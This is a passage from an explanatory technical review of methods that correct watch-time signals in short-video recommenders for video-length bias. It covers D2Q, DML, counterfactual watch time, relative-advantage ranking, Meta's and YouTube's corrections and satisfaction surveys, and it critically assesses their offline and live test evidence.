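Raw watch time did little better than guessing on the WeChat data. On the Kuaishou data, setting the label to zero for every view under five seconds produced over half of the exponential version's improvement in watch-time gain.

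The test defines interest by watch time. It counts a viewer as interested if they finish a clip of up to 18 seconds or watch more than 18 seconds of a longer one. Neither of the two views at the start of this section would count, although one viewer saw 90% of the clip. The table therefore shows how well each label recovers this rule, which may differ from what viewers like.

Zhao and colleagues also ran a week-long A/B test in the video feed of Huawei's browser. "Valid" views, defined much like the interested views in the offline test, rose by 8.4%, and the completion ratio rose by 4.8%. Average watch time rose by 1.3%, but the daily change ranged from −4% to +7.4%, so the gain could easily be due to chance. They did not report whether viewers were more satisfied.

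### Whether the distortions persist

Work from 2025 and 2026 still finds both distortions. Chang and colleagues report that predicted watch time on YouTube Shorts rises with video length, and say that their existing production model often looked more accurate than it was because it exploited the higher completion rates of short videos. They don't report what share of recommendations went to short and long clips, so their results don't show whether the imbalance is as severe as in the DVR experiments.

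In *Relative Advantage Debiasing for Watch-Time Prediction in Short-Video Recommendation*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, still describe a tendency to recommend too many long videos. They say a video's popularity and a viewer's habits also distort watch time. They retested the earlier labels on Kuaishou data by measuring how often a model correctly ranked two views by watch time. With a simple neural network, raw watch time scored 0.678, watch-time gain 0.693, and Zhao and colleagues' correction 0.698.

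Completion ratio scored only 0.568 in this retest, though it had beaten raw watch time in the 2023 one. The tests use different criteria. Liu and colleagues count an order as correct if it matches the seconds people watched, including any effect of video length, so a label that favours short videos will score poorly.

In *Multi-Granularity Distribution Modeling for Video Watch Time Prediction via Exponential-Gaussian Mixture Network*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese social app Xiaohongshu also found two peaks in watch time at each video length, which supports the idea of two kinds of watching. But they found that two averages are too simple, because individual videos varied more. A beauty video had a third peak because people replayed it, and a film compilation lost viewers at each change of scene.

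The lower peak is also an unreliable sign of dislike. In *You Don't Bring Me Flowers*, De Toni, Purificato and colleagues (2025) found that videos people reported or asked not to see had the same distribution of share watched as other videos in Kuaishou data from 2022. Among videos shown to the same person twice, people watched those they reported on the second showing for 10.7 seconds that time, compared with 10.5 seconds for those they never reported. Reporting takes several taps, which may account for some of that time, but people can watch a video for a long time and still report it.

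Length doesn't explain all the errors in watch-time forecasts. In *DADF*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) divided Kuaishou videos into four groups by length and found that the existing model overestimated short views and underestimated long ones in every group. Some of this error is unavoidable. If half the viewers leave a clip after 2 seconds and half stay for 30, the best single forecast is 16 seconds, which is 14 seconds too high for the first half and 14 too low for the second. But some of the error was predictable, because a correction that used more information about the viewer and video raised average time spent by 0.2 to 0.6% in three live tests.

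Gulevskaia, Trapeznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Exponential-Gaussian Mixtures for Watch-Time Distribution Prediction*, instead predict the probability of a quick skip separately from how long someone will watch if they stay. They tested this on VK's short-video platform for six weeks. In the first month, views under three seconds fell by 6.2% and dislikes by 8.3%, while total viewing time was almost unchanged (−0.03%). Total viewing time alone would not have shown the improvement. The method does not correct for video length, which the researchers list as a limitation.

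## Building training labels that correct for video length

Kuaishou's engineers have published two correction methods, D2Q (Zhan and colleagues, 2022) and DML (Zhang and colleagues, 2023), based on causal inference, the study of how to separate causes from associations. Both methods rank each viewing against other viewings of videos of similar length, but they are designed to remove different parts of length's influence.

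### The causal graph of watch time

Zhan and colleagues drew a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, to connect the viewer, the video, the video's length and the watch time. Arrows run from the viewer and the video to watch time, because people watch for longer when a video interests them. Another arrow runs from length to watch time, because a longer video offers more to watch. There is also an arrow from length to the video, because the recommender shows long videos more often.

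Length is a confounder, a factor that influences both what the system shows and what it measures. Suppose a viewer watches short cookery clips for an average of 6 seconds and long ones for 30, and short comedy clips for 8 seconds and long ones for 20. If 90% of the cookery clips in the logs are long and 90% of the comedy clips are short, the viewer's average watch time is 27.6 seconds for cookery and 9.2 for comedy. A model given only the topic would greatly overestimate this viewer's preference for cookery.

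Backdoor adjustment removes a confounder's influence by comparing cases within groups that share its value and then averaging over the groups. For watch time, the formula is:

E[watch time | do(viewer, video)] = Σ P(length = d) × E[watch time | viewer, video, length = d]

The sum runs over all lengths d. P is the share of all viewings that are of videos of that length, and E is an expected value. The "do" means the formula estimates what would happen if someone chose the pairing of viewer and video without letting length influence the choice. If half of all viewings are of long clips, cookery gets 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 30 = 18 seconds and comedy gets 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 20 = 14. The gap shrinks from 18.4 seconds to 4 because both topics now have the same mix of lengths.

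He, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Addressing Confounding Feature Issue for Causal Recommendation*, use the same formula but attribute the link between length and content to hidden common causes, such as the creator. Someone making a wedding video will tend to make it fairly long and set it to touching music, so a model may mistake the effect of length for an effect of the music. Removing length from the model's inputs doesn't solve this, because the model can still infer length from the music. Their system has a separate component for each of six length ranges and averages the components' predictions when it ranks a video.

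*A Survey on Causal Inference for Recommendation* (2023) lists backdoor adjustment as one of four approaches to confounding. *Tree based Progressive Regression Model for Watch-Time Prediction in Short-video Recommendation* (2023) presents another watch-time method, which applies backdoor adjustment by building separate decision trees for different values of the confounder.

### D2Q: predicting quantiles within length groups

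D2Q sorts viewings by video length and splits them into groups of equal size. Within each group, it replaces each watch time with its quantile, the share of viewings in the group that lasted at most that long. A single model learns to predict these quantiles for all the groups. To rank a new video, D2Q predicts its quantile and looks up the watch time at that quantile in the video's length group.

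Quantiles put all the length groups on the same scale, so they can share a model. A separate model for each group would take up too much space, and a single model trained on raw seconds would lose the benefit of the grouping.

D2Q deliberately restores some of length's influence when it converts the predicted quantile back into seconds. Zhan and colleagues consider length's effect on watch time natural and think a forecast should include it, so they want to remove only the arrow from length to the video in their causal graph. If a 10-second clip and a 60-second clip both have a predicted quantile of 0.7, the 60-second clip will normally have the longer predicted watch time and rank higher. D2Q can therefore make forecasts more accurate while still favouring long videos.

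D2Q also omits the backdoor formula's averaging over all lengths and compares videos only within their own length group. Zhan and colleagues call this an approximation, but in the cookery example it would predict 30 seconds for a long cookery clip and 8 for a short comedy clip, instead of the adjusted 18 and 14.

In a test on about 1.35 billion viewings from Kuaishou, a model trained on raw seconds put 68.4% of pairs of viewings in the right order by watch time. D2Q ordered 70.8% correctly with all video lengths in one group and 71.5% with 30 groups, so most of the improvement came from using quantiles rather than from correcting for length.

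Grouping by length mattered more for predicting watch time in seconds. The average error fell from 36.5 seconds with one group to 26.5 with 30. The model trained on seconds had an average error of 28.2. The error rose slightly with 50 or 100 groups, which Zhan and colleagues attribute to fewer viewings in each group.

In a 24-hour live test, a version of D2Q that also fed video length into its final layer raised watch time by 0.746% over the model trained on seconds. The margin of error was about 0.15 percentage points. Likes, follows, shares and comments did not change significantly.

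### DML: turning seconds into percentile ranks

Zhang and colleagues separate a video's length from its other features in their causal graph, and add the match between viewer and video as an intermediate step. They want to measure only the effect of this match. DML, short for Debiased Multiple-semantics-extracting Labeling, therefore aims to remove the direct effect of length on watch time that D2Q keeps. It does this while preparing the labels, so engineers can use it without redesigning the recommender. The main label is the watch-time percentile rank, which DML assigns as follows:

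1. Take all viewings of videos of one length and sort them by watch time, shortest first.
2. Choose how many percentile groups to use and what share of the viewings each should contain.
3. Cut the sorted list into those groups.
4. Label every viewing in a group with the total share of viewings in that group and all the groups below it.
5. Repeat the process for each of the other lengths.

Suppose five people watch 10-second clips for 2, 4, 6, 9 and 10 seconds, and five people watch 60-second clips for 5, 10, 15, 40 and 60 seconds. DML divides the views of each clip length into percentile groups, in this case five equal ones. The 9-second view is the fourth shortest among the 10-second clips, so its label is 0.8. The 15-second view is the third shortest among the 60-second clips, so its label is 0.6. If DML ranked all ten views together, the two labels would be swapped. D2Q would also assign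 quantiles of 0.8 and 0.6, but a model that predicted them perfectly would convert them back to 9 and 15 seconds, so it would rank the longer clip first.

In practice, DML makes the percentile groups unequal. When Zhang and colleagues used 300 equal groups, views of 0 to 3 seconds were split among 41 labels, as many as views of 40 to 90 seconds. Training would have given as much weight to the difference between a one-second swipe and a two-second one as to much larger differences in watch time.

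DML therefore puts more views into each group with short watch times. If the groups in the example held 40%, 20%, 20% and 20% of the views, the 2-second and 4-second views would share a label of 0.4. The 9-second and 15-second views would keep their labels of 0.8 and 0.6. Zhang and colleagues chose the actual group sizes from experience, using a curve with three adjustable parameters.

### Effective views and long views

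DML also creates yes-or-no labels for whether someone watched for a substantial time. An "effective view" reaches at least the median watch time, and a "long view" reaches at least the 75th percentile. The length-corrected versions take each threshold from views of videos of the same length. In the example, the median is 6 seconds for the 9-second view and 15 seconds for the 15-second view, so both are effective. The 75th percentiles are 9 and 40 seconds, so only the 9-second view is long.

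Some viewers and videos rarely reach these thresholds. A person who swipes quickly might have almost no effective views, even though they watch some clips longer than others. Zhang and colleagues therefore add two more versions of each label. The viewer-side version compares a view with the same viewer's other views, and the video-side version compares it with other people's views of the same video. For someone whose median watch time is 3 seconds, a 5-second view counts as effective under the viewer-side version even if most people watch that clip for longer.

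The viewer-side label can bring duration bias back, because it compares videos of all lengths with a single median. Liu and colleagues later split each viewer's history into ranges of video length to avoid this. The video-side label marks roughly half of a video's viewings as effective, whether the video is excellent or dull. It can help a model learn which viewers a video suits, but the model needs other labels to learn which videos people generally prefer.

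### What the tests found

Zhang and colleagues trained several models on 23 hours of Kuaishou logs and tested them on the following hour. The ranking score in the table is averaged over viewers, and random guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | Ranking score | Average error in watch time |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting seconds directly | 0.640 | 24.2 seconds |
| Weighted logistic regression | 0.655 | 23.6 seconds |
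| Ordinal regression, which emphasises order | 0.647 | 22.9 seconds |
| D2Q | 0.658 | 22.7 seconds |
| DML | 0.662 | 21.8 seconds |

DML's advantage over D2Q is small but appears on both measures. To test which parts of DML mattered, the researchers changed them one at a time. Performance fell when they ranked all video lengths together and when they replaced percentile rank with completion ratio. It also fell when the percentile groups held equal numbers of viewings or covered equal spans of seconds. Removing the length-corrected effective-view label lowered performance more than removing the viewer-side or video-side version.

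All of these offline comparisons score predictions against actual watch time, so they show that DML's labels help a model predict watch time, but not that a higher rank means greater interest.

The live A/B test ran for five days in two Kuaishou feeds. The table gives each method's change relative to weighted logistic regression, which YouTube's engineers described in 2016.

| Labels or method | Featured feed: watch time | Featured feed: app usage | Slide feed: watch time | Slide feed: app usage |
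|---|---|---|---|---|
| D2Q | +0.273% | +0.114% | +0.358% | +0.135% |
| Percentile rank, no length correction | +0.694% | +0.207% | +0.648% | +0.228% |
| Percentile rank, corrected for length | +1.048% | +0.332% | +1.080% | +0.412% |
| Corrected rank plus three effective-view labels | +2.230% | +0.773% | +2.057% | +0.709% |
| Corrected rank plus three long-view labels | +1.549% | +0.566% | +1.284% | +0.555% |

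Correcting the rank for length added 0.35 percentage points of watch time in the Featured feed, about a sixth of the best version's total gain. Uncorrected percentile ranks contributed 0.69 points, and effective-view labels contributed 1.18. Zhang and colleagues did not test effective-view labels without any corrections, so part of the 1.18 points may come from giving the model more targets to learn.

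They report no margins of error. If the test was about as large as the earlier D2Q test, gains of more than two percent are unlikely to be due to chance. But higher watch time is weak evidence that the labels capture interest better, because watch time is the proxy whose accuracy is in doubt.

### When viewers like some lengths more than others

Backdoor adjustment gives every kind of video the same mix of lengths. Zhang and colleagues say this is hard to reproduce during labelling because they can't change a video's length. They argue instead that length has roughly equal influence across length groups because each group has the same distribution of labels.

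Ranking watch times within groups of videos of similar length produces the same distribution of ranks in every group, whatever people think of the videos. Liu and colleagues prove that such a rank is statistically independent of the group. Like watch-time gain, it therefore removes both the length bias and any real difference in how much people like videos of different lengths.

Suppose viewers like 80 of the 100 long clips they watch and 20 of the 100 short ones, and always watch the clips they like for longer than others of the same length. The effective-view label marks the 50 longest viewings at each length, so it misses 30 long clips that viewers liked and includes 30 short clips that they didn't. Of the 200 labels, 60 are wrong, even though watch time perfectly separates liked from disliked clips within each length.

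Ranking watch time among clips of the same length can also understate a preference for a topic when that topic is concentrated at one length. Suppose people always watch tutorials for longer than pranks of the same length. If both topics are equally common at each length, tutorials have an average rank of about 0.75 and pranks about 0.25. If 90% of long clips are tutorials and 90% of short clips are pranks, the averages move to about 0.6 and 0.4, because most tutorials are ranked mainly against other tutorials. Averaging each topic's ranks equally over both lengths, as backdoor adjustment requires, would restore 0.75 and 0.25.

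Zhao and colleagues (2023) call it unreasonable to assume that interest has the same distribution at every video length. Length and interest both depend on a video's content, so they are likely to be correlated. The causal graphs behind these methods also suggest a correlation. For example, if creators make wedding videos longer than jokes, and people like one more than the other, average interest will differ by length.

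The evidence on how much it differs is mixed. He et al. found that video length had almost no linear correlation with likes on Kuaishou or with reading comments on WeChat. This gives some support to the assumption, but correlations with rare actions can be small even when the differences matter. For example, if half the clips are short with a 1% like rate and half are long with a 2% like rate, the correlation between length and likes is only about 0.04.

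By contrast, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2024) found in *Counteracting Duration Bias in Video Recommendation via Counterfactual Watch Time* that among videos people watched to the end, longer ones received likes and shares more often. A top rank may therefore indicate more interest when the video is long. The two findings are compatible, because people who finish a long video may be unusually interested in it.

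A test in the 2023 paper by Zhao and colleagues also gave mixed results. Among WeChat clips of up to 16 seconds, the model chose slightly better top videos when trained on D2Q's labels than on raw watch time, scoring 0.565 against 0.554. Among clips of more than 42 seconds, it did slightly worse with D2Q's labels, scoring 0.544 against 0.548. The researchers attribute the weaker result on long clips to noisy watching, the time people take to decide whether they like a video, so the result doesn't directly show that interest varies with length.

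More recent systems make similar assumptions. Chang and colleagues use a model to predict engagement on YouTube Shorts from video length, viewer habits and session context, and they separate this predictable engagement from preference. If viewers prefer a certain length, the correction may remove some of that preference too.

### Ranking against the viewer's own history

DML's percentile rank removes only the average difference in interest between video lengths. A person who likes long videos more than other people do will still get high ranks for them, because the comparison group includes everyone who watched videos of that length, so a model can still learn individual preferences for long or short videos.

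The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes an update to Kuaishou's generative recommender that ranks each watch time against the viewer's past watch times for videos of similar length. Longer videos are less common, so the method groups them into wider length ranges to have enough viewings to compare.

The system then uses the ranks for reinforcement learning, which trains a model with rewards and penalties. Viewings in the top quarter of the rank scores in each training batch get +1, disliked videos get −1, and the rest get 0. The ranks can't show that someone prefers longer videos overall. A person who loves most tutorials of about a minute but is bored by most 10-second jokes will still generate rewards for the jokes they watched longest.

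Correcting watch time for video length did not make it a substitute for other kinds of feedback. In a live comparison on the main Kuaishou feed, the length-corrected reward raised time in the app by 0.30% and comments by 0.9% relative to the first OneRec. A reward model that combined several recommendation objectives raised time in the app by 0.27% and comments by 15.5%.

### What "causal" means without randomised exposure

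Backdoor adjustment estimates a causal effect only if the causal graph is right and the data include all the confounders that matter. Zhan and colleagues include the viewer's location, device and time of viewing, for example, but logs can't record every reason someone has time for a long video. The data must also include comparable videos at each length. If there are hardly any 10-second wedding videos, a model has little data for estimating how long people would watch one.

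The recommender's own choices can also distort the labels. The 15-second view in the earlier example ranked third out of five, so its label was 0.6. Suppose the system had shown the 60-second clips only to people it expected to enjoy them, and those people had watched for 15, 30, 40, 50 and 60 seconds. The same 15-second view would then rank last, with a label of 0.2, because it would be compared with a different audience's views.

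Randomly choosing which videos people see would remove this selection effect. Kuaishou's public dataset KuaiRand includes some randomly shown videos. However, random recommendations can make people's feeds worse, and He and colleagues describe collecting such data as risky for a platform.

Random exposure also wouldn't remove length's direct effect on watch time, because a randomly shown 60-second clip still offers more to watch than a 10-second one. Measuring that effect would require showing people versions of the same video that differ only in length. This is usually impractical because outside creators make the videos, and cutting a video normally changes its content.

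Sometimes the content determines a video's length. A recipe with twelve steps, for example, may need a longer video than one with three. Length is then part of how the content affects watch time rather than a confounder. He et al. show that removing length's influence in this case requires a different calculation, which isolates the effect that passes through the match between viewer and video. Their backdoor formula can only approximate that effect.

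In its A/B tests, Kuaishou randomised which version of the recommender people used, so the results are good evidence that changing the labels caused people to watch more. But Kuaishou did not randomise video length or test whether a given label reflects a viewer's interest.

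## Counterfactual and baseline corrections to watch time

D2Q (Zhan and colleagues) and DML (Zhang and colleagues) rank viewings within groups of clips of similar length, which gives roughly the same top rank to everyone who watches a clip to the end. One viewer of a 10-second clip may have had just enough and another may have wanted a minute more, but the log records 10 seconds for both. Later methods try to recover this difference in interest. They differ in what they treat as the viewer's true signal, and so in what they try to remove.

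### If the video had not ended

In their 2024 paper, Zhao and colleagues call the missing quantity counterfactual watch time: how long someone would have watched if the video had been long enough. A person who leaves after 9 seconds reveals it exactly. A person who reaches the end reveals only a minimum. In symbols:

observed watch time = min(counterfactual watch time, video length)

Two patterns in data from Kuaishou and WeChat fit this account. People replay short clips more often than long ones, as if the short clips ended before they had seen enough. Watch times for clips of a given length also cluster near zero and near the full length, as they would if desired watch times followed a single bell curve whose ends were cut off at those two limits. But Zhao and colleagues (2023) attributed the same two peaks to uninterested and interested viewing, so the peaks can't show which account is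 right.

To turn time into interest, the 2024 paper borrows from economics. It assumes that each further second brings less enjoyment than the last, that every second costs the viewer the same amount, c, and that the viewer stops when another second is no longer worth its cost. With a logarithmic enjoyment curve, a counterfactual watch time of t seconds corresponds to an interest score of:

r = exp(−1 / (c × (t + 1)))

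With c set to 0.1, for example, 9 seconds scores 0.37 and 15 seconds scores 0.54. This method ranks 15 seconds of a 60-second clip above 9 seconds of a 10-second clip, whereas watch-time gain and DML both rank the 9-second view first. Because neither viewer reached the end, the method makes no correction and counts a second the same in both clips.

Zhao and colleagues treat finished views differently from unfinished ones, using a method from survival analysis, which estimates lifetimes even when some patients outlive the study. For an unfinished view, training penalises any gap between predicted and observed interest, but for a finished view it mainly penalises predictions that are too low. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that pushing predictions up for every finished view can't measure interest precisely.

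Treating finished views differently from other views matters more where people finish more videos. Viewers finished 45.5% of viewings in the WeChat data and 17.5% in the Kuaishou data. Treating finished views like any others clearly lowered performance on WeChat but barely lowered it on Kuaishou.

The new method scored about 0.735 at identifying interested views in the Kuaishou data with each of three standard models, while the 2023 correction scored 0.730 with one model and about 0.688 with the other two. But the test, like the 2023 one, counts a view as interested if the viewer reaches a watch-time cut-off or finishes a clip shorter than the cut-off. This rule is a threshold on counterfactual watch time, so the test favours the new method.

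The economic argument also assumes that people stop watching when it is best for them to stop. The impulsive viewer in Kleinberg and colleagues' model keeps watching past that point. If people do the same within a single clip, this method will count the extra watch time as strong interest.

### Watching more than usual

Liu and colleagues at ByteDance look for viewings that are long relative to everyone's viewings of the same video and to the same viewer's viewings of other videos, which are grouped by range of video length. Each comparison gives a rank between 0 and 1.

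Relative advantage debiasing then combines the two ranks. It converts each rank into a position on a standard bell curve, adds the positions, divides by √2 and converts the result back into a rank. A view that ranks at 0.8 for the video and 0.6 for the viewer gets a combined score of 0.78. This is higher than their average of 0.7 because the method treats the ranks as separate pieces of evidence, and both are above the midpoint of 0.5.

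Comparing viewings of the same video removes the effect of all its fixed properties, including length, topic and creator, without the need to identify each one. Like DML's video-side label, this comparison also removes the video's general quality, so only comparisons with viewers' own histories can show which videos people tend to prefer.

The live test is consistent with this. Video-side ranks alone raised watch time by 0.06%, viewer-side ranks by 0.25% and the combination by 0.32%. In the offline retest, raw watch time scored 0.678, counterfactual watch time 0.710 and the combined ranks 0.718. However, the ranks depend on having enough history. In the public Kuaishou data, each viewer in the least active tenth and each video in the least viewed tenth had at most ten viewings.

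Meta replaces the stored histories with a second prediction. Its main model forecasts how long a viewer will watch a video, using all the available information. Li, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *MBD*, add a small branch that receives only a few chosen features, such as the viewer's profile and the video's length. The branch predicts the average forecast for that combination and how widely forecasts vary around it. The corrected score is:

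(forecast − expected forecast) / expected spread

If the main model predicts 45 seconds and the branch predicts a mean of 30 with a standard deviation of 15, the score is +1, or about the 84th percentile of a normal distribution. The formula resembles watch-time gain, but the branch can handle feature combinations too rare to have reliable averages.

The correction removed nearly all of the score's correlation with video length, leaving it at 0.003. Meta trained its main model on the logarithm of watch time, which had a correlation of 0.22 with length. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.51, so the model exaggerated the effect of length, as the models in the DVR experiments had done.

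Li and colleagues call the result unbiased "under a user-defined notion of 'unbiasedness'", where the user is the engineer who picks the features. Meta's live versions corrected for length, format (photo or video) and how many views a post already had.

*AlignPxtr* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar method from Kuaishou that also works on likes and follows. The method either subtracts the average prediction for a given condition or ranks predictions within that condition. Like the rankings within length groups, it assumes that a viewer's true interest is independent of every factor it corrects for, so the score will be wrong if interest varies with one of them.

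### A better forecast of seconds

Yang and colleagues, also at Kuaishou, correct the watch-time forecast itself rather than look for a signal behind watch time. Their method, DADF, leaves an existing model unchanged and multiplies its forecast by a learned correction factor. If the model forecasts 20 seconds and the factor is 0.6, the ranker receives 12 seconds. This lets Kuaishou improve a forecast without rebuilding the model and everything that depends on it.

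Some of the old model's error was predictable from other information, and DADF gets part of that information from predictions of other types of engagement. Removing these predictions reduced ranking accuracy more than removing any other single component.

DADF improves some models more than others. On a public Kuaishou dataset, it cut the average error by 7.6% for a model trained on raw seconds and by only 0.4% for D2Q. On Kuaishou's production logs, it cut the error by 12.6%, and the company now uses it for all traffic in three parts of its ranking system.

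DADF uses video length only to choose among four correction networks. Yang and colleagues state that they are not estimating interest with the effect of length removed. DADF's "debiasing" therefore means predicting watch time more accurately, including the seconds watched because a video is long.

### The measurement gap on YouTube Shorts

Chang and colleagues at Google use the term "measurement gap" for the difference between the behaviour a recommender records and the preference it should measure. Their Factorized Latent Value Model (FLVM) treats watching, finishing, liking, sharing, disliking and survey-style answers as noisy measurements of a hidden quantity they call latent value. They note in a footnote that the term does not mean long-term value to the user.

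FLVM makes each prediction along two paths. The baseline path receives only the video's length, the viewer's habits and the session context. It has no information about how well the video suits the viewer, so it predicts what this person would typically do with a video of this length in this session. The latent path receives all the features available when the feed is ranking videos, and it supplies the rest:

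final log-odds = baseline log-odds + latent advantage

Suppose the baseline gives a 0.7% chance that one viewer will like a clip and a 27% chance that another will. A latent advantage of 2 in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) raises the first figure to 4.7% and the second to 73%. The probabilities are still far apart because the first viewer rarely likes anything, but the model's estimate of preference is the same for both.

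The prediction depends only on the sum of the two paths, so ordinary training could divide it between them in many ways. FLVM prevents this with a stop-gradient. Training a neural network involves passing errors backwards and adjusting the parts that contributed to them. The stop-gradient blocks the main error from reaching the baseline, which learns instead from the error it would make if it predicted alone. The latent path then learns only what the baseline could not predict.

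The separation may still be incomplete because the latent path also receives the video's length and could encode it. However, Chang and colleagues found that the part of the final score based on watching stayed roughly flat across video lengths.

The baseline may also remove some real enthusiasm because, like DML's labels, it depends on which viewers the recommender chose for videos of each length.

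### Three hidden factors and one score

The latent path describes each viewer-video pair with three factors: consumption, active engagement and valence (whether a reaction is positive or negative). Suppose three people watch a clip to the end, then one scrolls on, one taps like and one taps dislike. Their consumption is the same. Active engagement distinguishes the two who tapped from the one who scrolled on, and valence distinguishes the like from the dislike.

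A model with three hidden factors could mix consumption, active engagement and valence together and still predict behaviour equally well. Chang and colleagues therefore restrict which factors can affect which predictions. Watching and finishing depend on consumption, while explicit feedback depends on both active engagement and valence. The model also can't reverse a factor's direction, so high valence can't represent dislike.

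In each of three training runs from scratch, liked videos and those with explicit negative feedback differed most on valence, by 1.7 to 2 standard deviations. The valence factor is therefore stable, but the model learned it from likes and dislikes, so the result is weak evidence that it measures enjoyment more broadly.

The final score uses consumption and valence. It leaves out active engagement, because a tendency to react doesn't show whether the reaction is positive. It also leaves out the baseline, so a video gets no credit for watch time that its length alone would predict. Chang and colleagues do not publish the formula that combines consumption and valence. As with the older weighted sums, someone at YouTube has to decide how much to weight watching relative to a positive reaction.

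### What the YouTube tests found

The table compares FLVM with YouTube's existing model by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct, averaged over stricter and looser cut-offs. Random guessing would score about the same as the overall frequency of the behaviour.

| Behaviour | Existing model | FLVM | Baseline path alone | Latent path alone |
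|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finishing the video | 0.690 | 0.672 | 0.307 | 0.662 |
| Liking | 0.252 | 0.319 | 0.186 | 0.072 |
| Disliking | 0.0038 | 0.0054 | 0.0035 | 0.0035 |

FLVM predicted likes and dislikes better, although dislikes remain very hard to predict. Its typical error in watch time was also about 5% lower.

FLVM was worse at predicting whether people would finish a video. Chang and colleagues found that it did slightly better than the existing model on videos over 60 seconds and slightly worse on shorter ones. They take this as a sign that FLVM captures preference better and relies less on the high completion rates of short clips. But FLVM's full prediction also uses length, through the baseline, so this can't be the whole explanation. Passing everything about watching through a single factor may lose some detail.

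The better prediction of likes doesn't directly improve the feed's ranking, because the final score omits the baseline and the latent path alone predicts likes poorly. This is less damaging than it looks because the test pools all viewers. A model scores well partly by identifying viewers who often like videos, which doesn't help it choose between two clips for the same person.

In a 14-day A/B test, FLVM raised YouTube's "primary viewer enjoyment metric" by 2.67%. Guardrail metrics, which platforms track to catch unintended harm, were neutral. A measure of how well newly uploaded videos attracted early engagement and then reached a wider audience rose by more than 2%.

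The paper does not define the enjoyment metric or name the guardrails, and it gives no margin of error. If the metric comes from surveys, the result is evidence that viewers were more satisfied, but it is much weaker evidence if YouTube calculates the metric from likes or watch time, because FLVM trains on both.

### Success measured in engagement

The other live tests have a more obvious problem, because their main outcomes are the kinds of behaviour that the corrections were meant to avoid taking at face value.

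| Method | Main live results |
|---|---|
| Counterfactual watch time | Watch time +2.9%, "valid" views +2.5% |
| Relative advantage debiasing, both ranks | Watch time +0.32%, active days +0.03% |
| MBD, correcting for length | Watch time +0.20%, likes +0.17% |
| AlignPxtr, on Kuaishou Lite | Time in the app +1.1%, active days +0.27% |
| DADF, in three parts of the system | Time per device +0.20% to +0.65% |
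| FLVM | "Viewer enjoyment" +2.67% |

A ranker that predicts engagement more accurately should produce more engagement, even if it has learned nothing new about interest. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, viewers can benefit less even as their sessions get longer. Either a successful measure of interest or a better predictor of engagement would produce the results in the table, and the same is true of much of the evidence for D2Q and DML.

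Meta's analysis of its own correction still uses watch time to judge quality. After the change, views of clips under 5 seconds fell by 0.83% and their total watch time by 0.64%, which Li and colleagues describe as pruning low-value views. Views of videos lasting 5 to 10 minutes rose by 0.13% and their watch time by 0.73%, which the paper presents as surfacing high-quality content. In both cases, the evidence of quality is that watch time fell less or rose more than views did.

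One of AlignPxtr's corrections raised watch time on Kuaishou Lite by 2.1% and cut the number of videos viewed by 1.7%. Lin and colleagues consider this a good trade because active days and time in the app also rose, but those also measure engagement.

More engagement may be enough reason for a company to adopt a method. In *Invariant Feature Learning for Counterfactual Watch-time Prediction in Video Recommendation*, Jin, Ren and colleagues call accurate watch-time prediction vital because longer watch time helps retain users and increase revenue. They train a model to make its representations of viewers and videos statistically independent of video length. Like D2Q, their method keeps length's direct effect on watch time in its predictions.

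A more convincing test would use an outcome that is neither engagement nor one of the model's training labels. For example, a platform could randomly assign people to the old or the new ranking and later ask both groups whether their time was well spent. None of the papers in the table reports a test like this, unless YouTube's enjoyment metric counts as such an outcome.

### Topic, arousal and compulsive viewing

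Most of these corrections deal with length, format, popularity, viewer habits or session context. Lin and colleagues also list content category as a source of bias. For example, educational videos may get fewer likes than entertainment videos that viewers find equally valuable. They correct for four factors in their live tests but do not name them, so it is unclear whether Kuaishou has ever adjusted for topic.

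Liu and colleagues' video-side rank by default removes the average effects of a video's topic, its quality, and how exciting or upsetting it is, because these are the same for everyone who watches it. The viewer-side rank brings these differences back. None of the papers treats emotional arousal or compulsive viewing as a separate bias.

Suppose a model predicts that someone will watch a 30-second clip of a street fight for 26 seconds and a 30-second clip about bicycle repair for 20. A baseline that uses only clip length, the viewer's habits and session context is the same for both, say 15 seconds with a spread of 10. Subtracting the baseline and dividing by the spread gives scores of 1.1 for the fight and 0.5 for the repair, so the fight still ranks first. The order would be the same whether the extra six seconds came from enjoyment, alarm or an inability to look away.

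If arousing videos hold people longer than calm ones of the same length, these baselines leave that advantage in place and count it as preference. Similarly, a baseline for viewer habits adjusts for someone who watches a lot of everything, but not for particular videos that the same person finds hard to stop watching.

FLVM could do better than the others here, because its valence factor can lower the score of a video that people watch and then dislike. But dislikes are rare, and people who can't look away from a video may not press any button. Survey answers could supply some of the missing information, although Chang and colleagues do not report how much these answers contribute.

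Adding topic to the baseline would create a different problem. Suppose a viewer usually watches 30-second cookery clips for 24 seconds and 30-second news clips for 8, and the model predicts 25 seconds for a new cookery clip and 11 for a news clip. Subtracting the viewer's usual time for each topic leaves 1 second for cookery and 3 for news, so the feed would show news to someone who prefers cookery.

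Subtracting everyone's average for each topic would preserve this viewer's unusual taste for cookery. But it would assume that people are equally interested in every topic, which is less plausible than assuming they are equally interested in videos of every length. Logs can show that people watch fights for longer than repairs. Engineers need other evidence, such as what viewers say they wanted to see, to decide how much of that difference is bias.

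## Asking viewers what they want with surveys

Viewing logs can't show whether people enjoyed a video or just couldn't stop watching, so several platforms now ask them through short surveys in the feed. Viewers answer very few of these surveys, so engineers need a way to use those answers to score every video.

### From a few answers to a score for every video

To survey viewers, a platform picks viewings at random and asks one question about each. On Facebook Reels, Meta asks "To what extent does this video match your interests?" and viewers answer on a scale from 1 to 5. Kuaishou asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" and offers the answers "Satisfied", "Dissatisfied" and "Uncertain". Li, He and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* that Kuaishou shows its question in about 0.5% of viewings and that people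 respond less than 2% of the time. Kuaishou therefore gets fewer than one answer per 10,000 viewings.

The people who answer surveys are not a random sample. In *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias*, Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues (2020) found that satisfied viewers responded more often than dissatisfied ones in a large Google recommender. They corrected for this with inverse propensity weighting, in which a model estimates how likely each person was to respond and each answer gets a weight of one divided by that probability.

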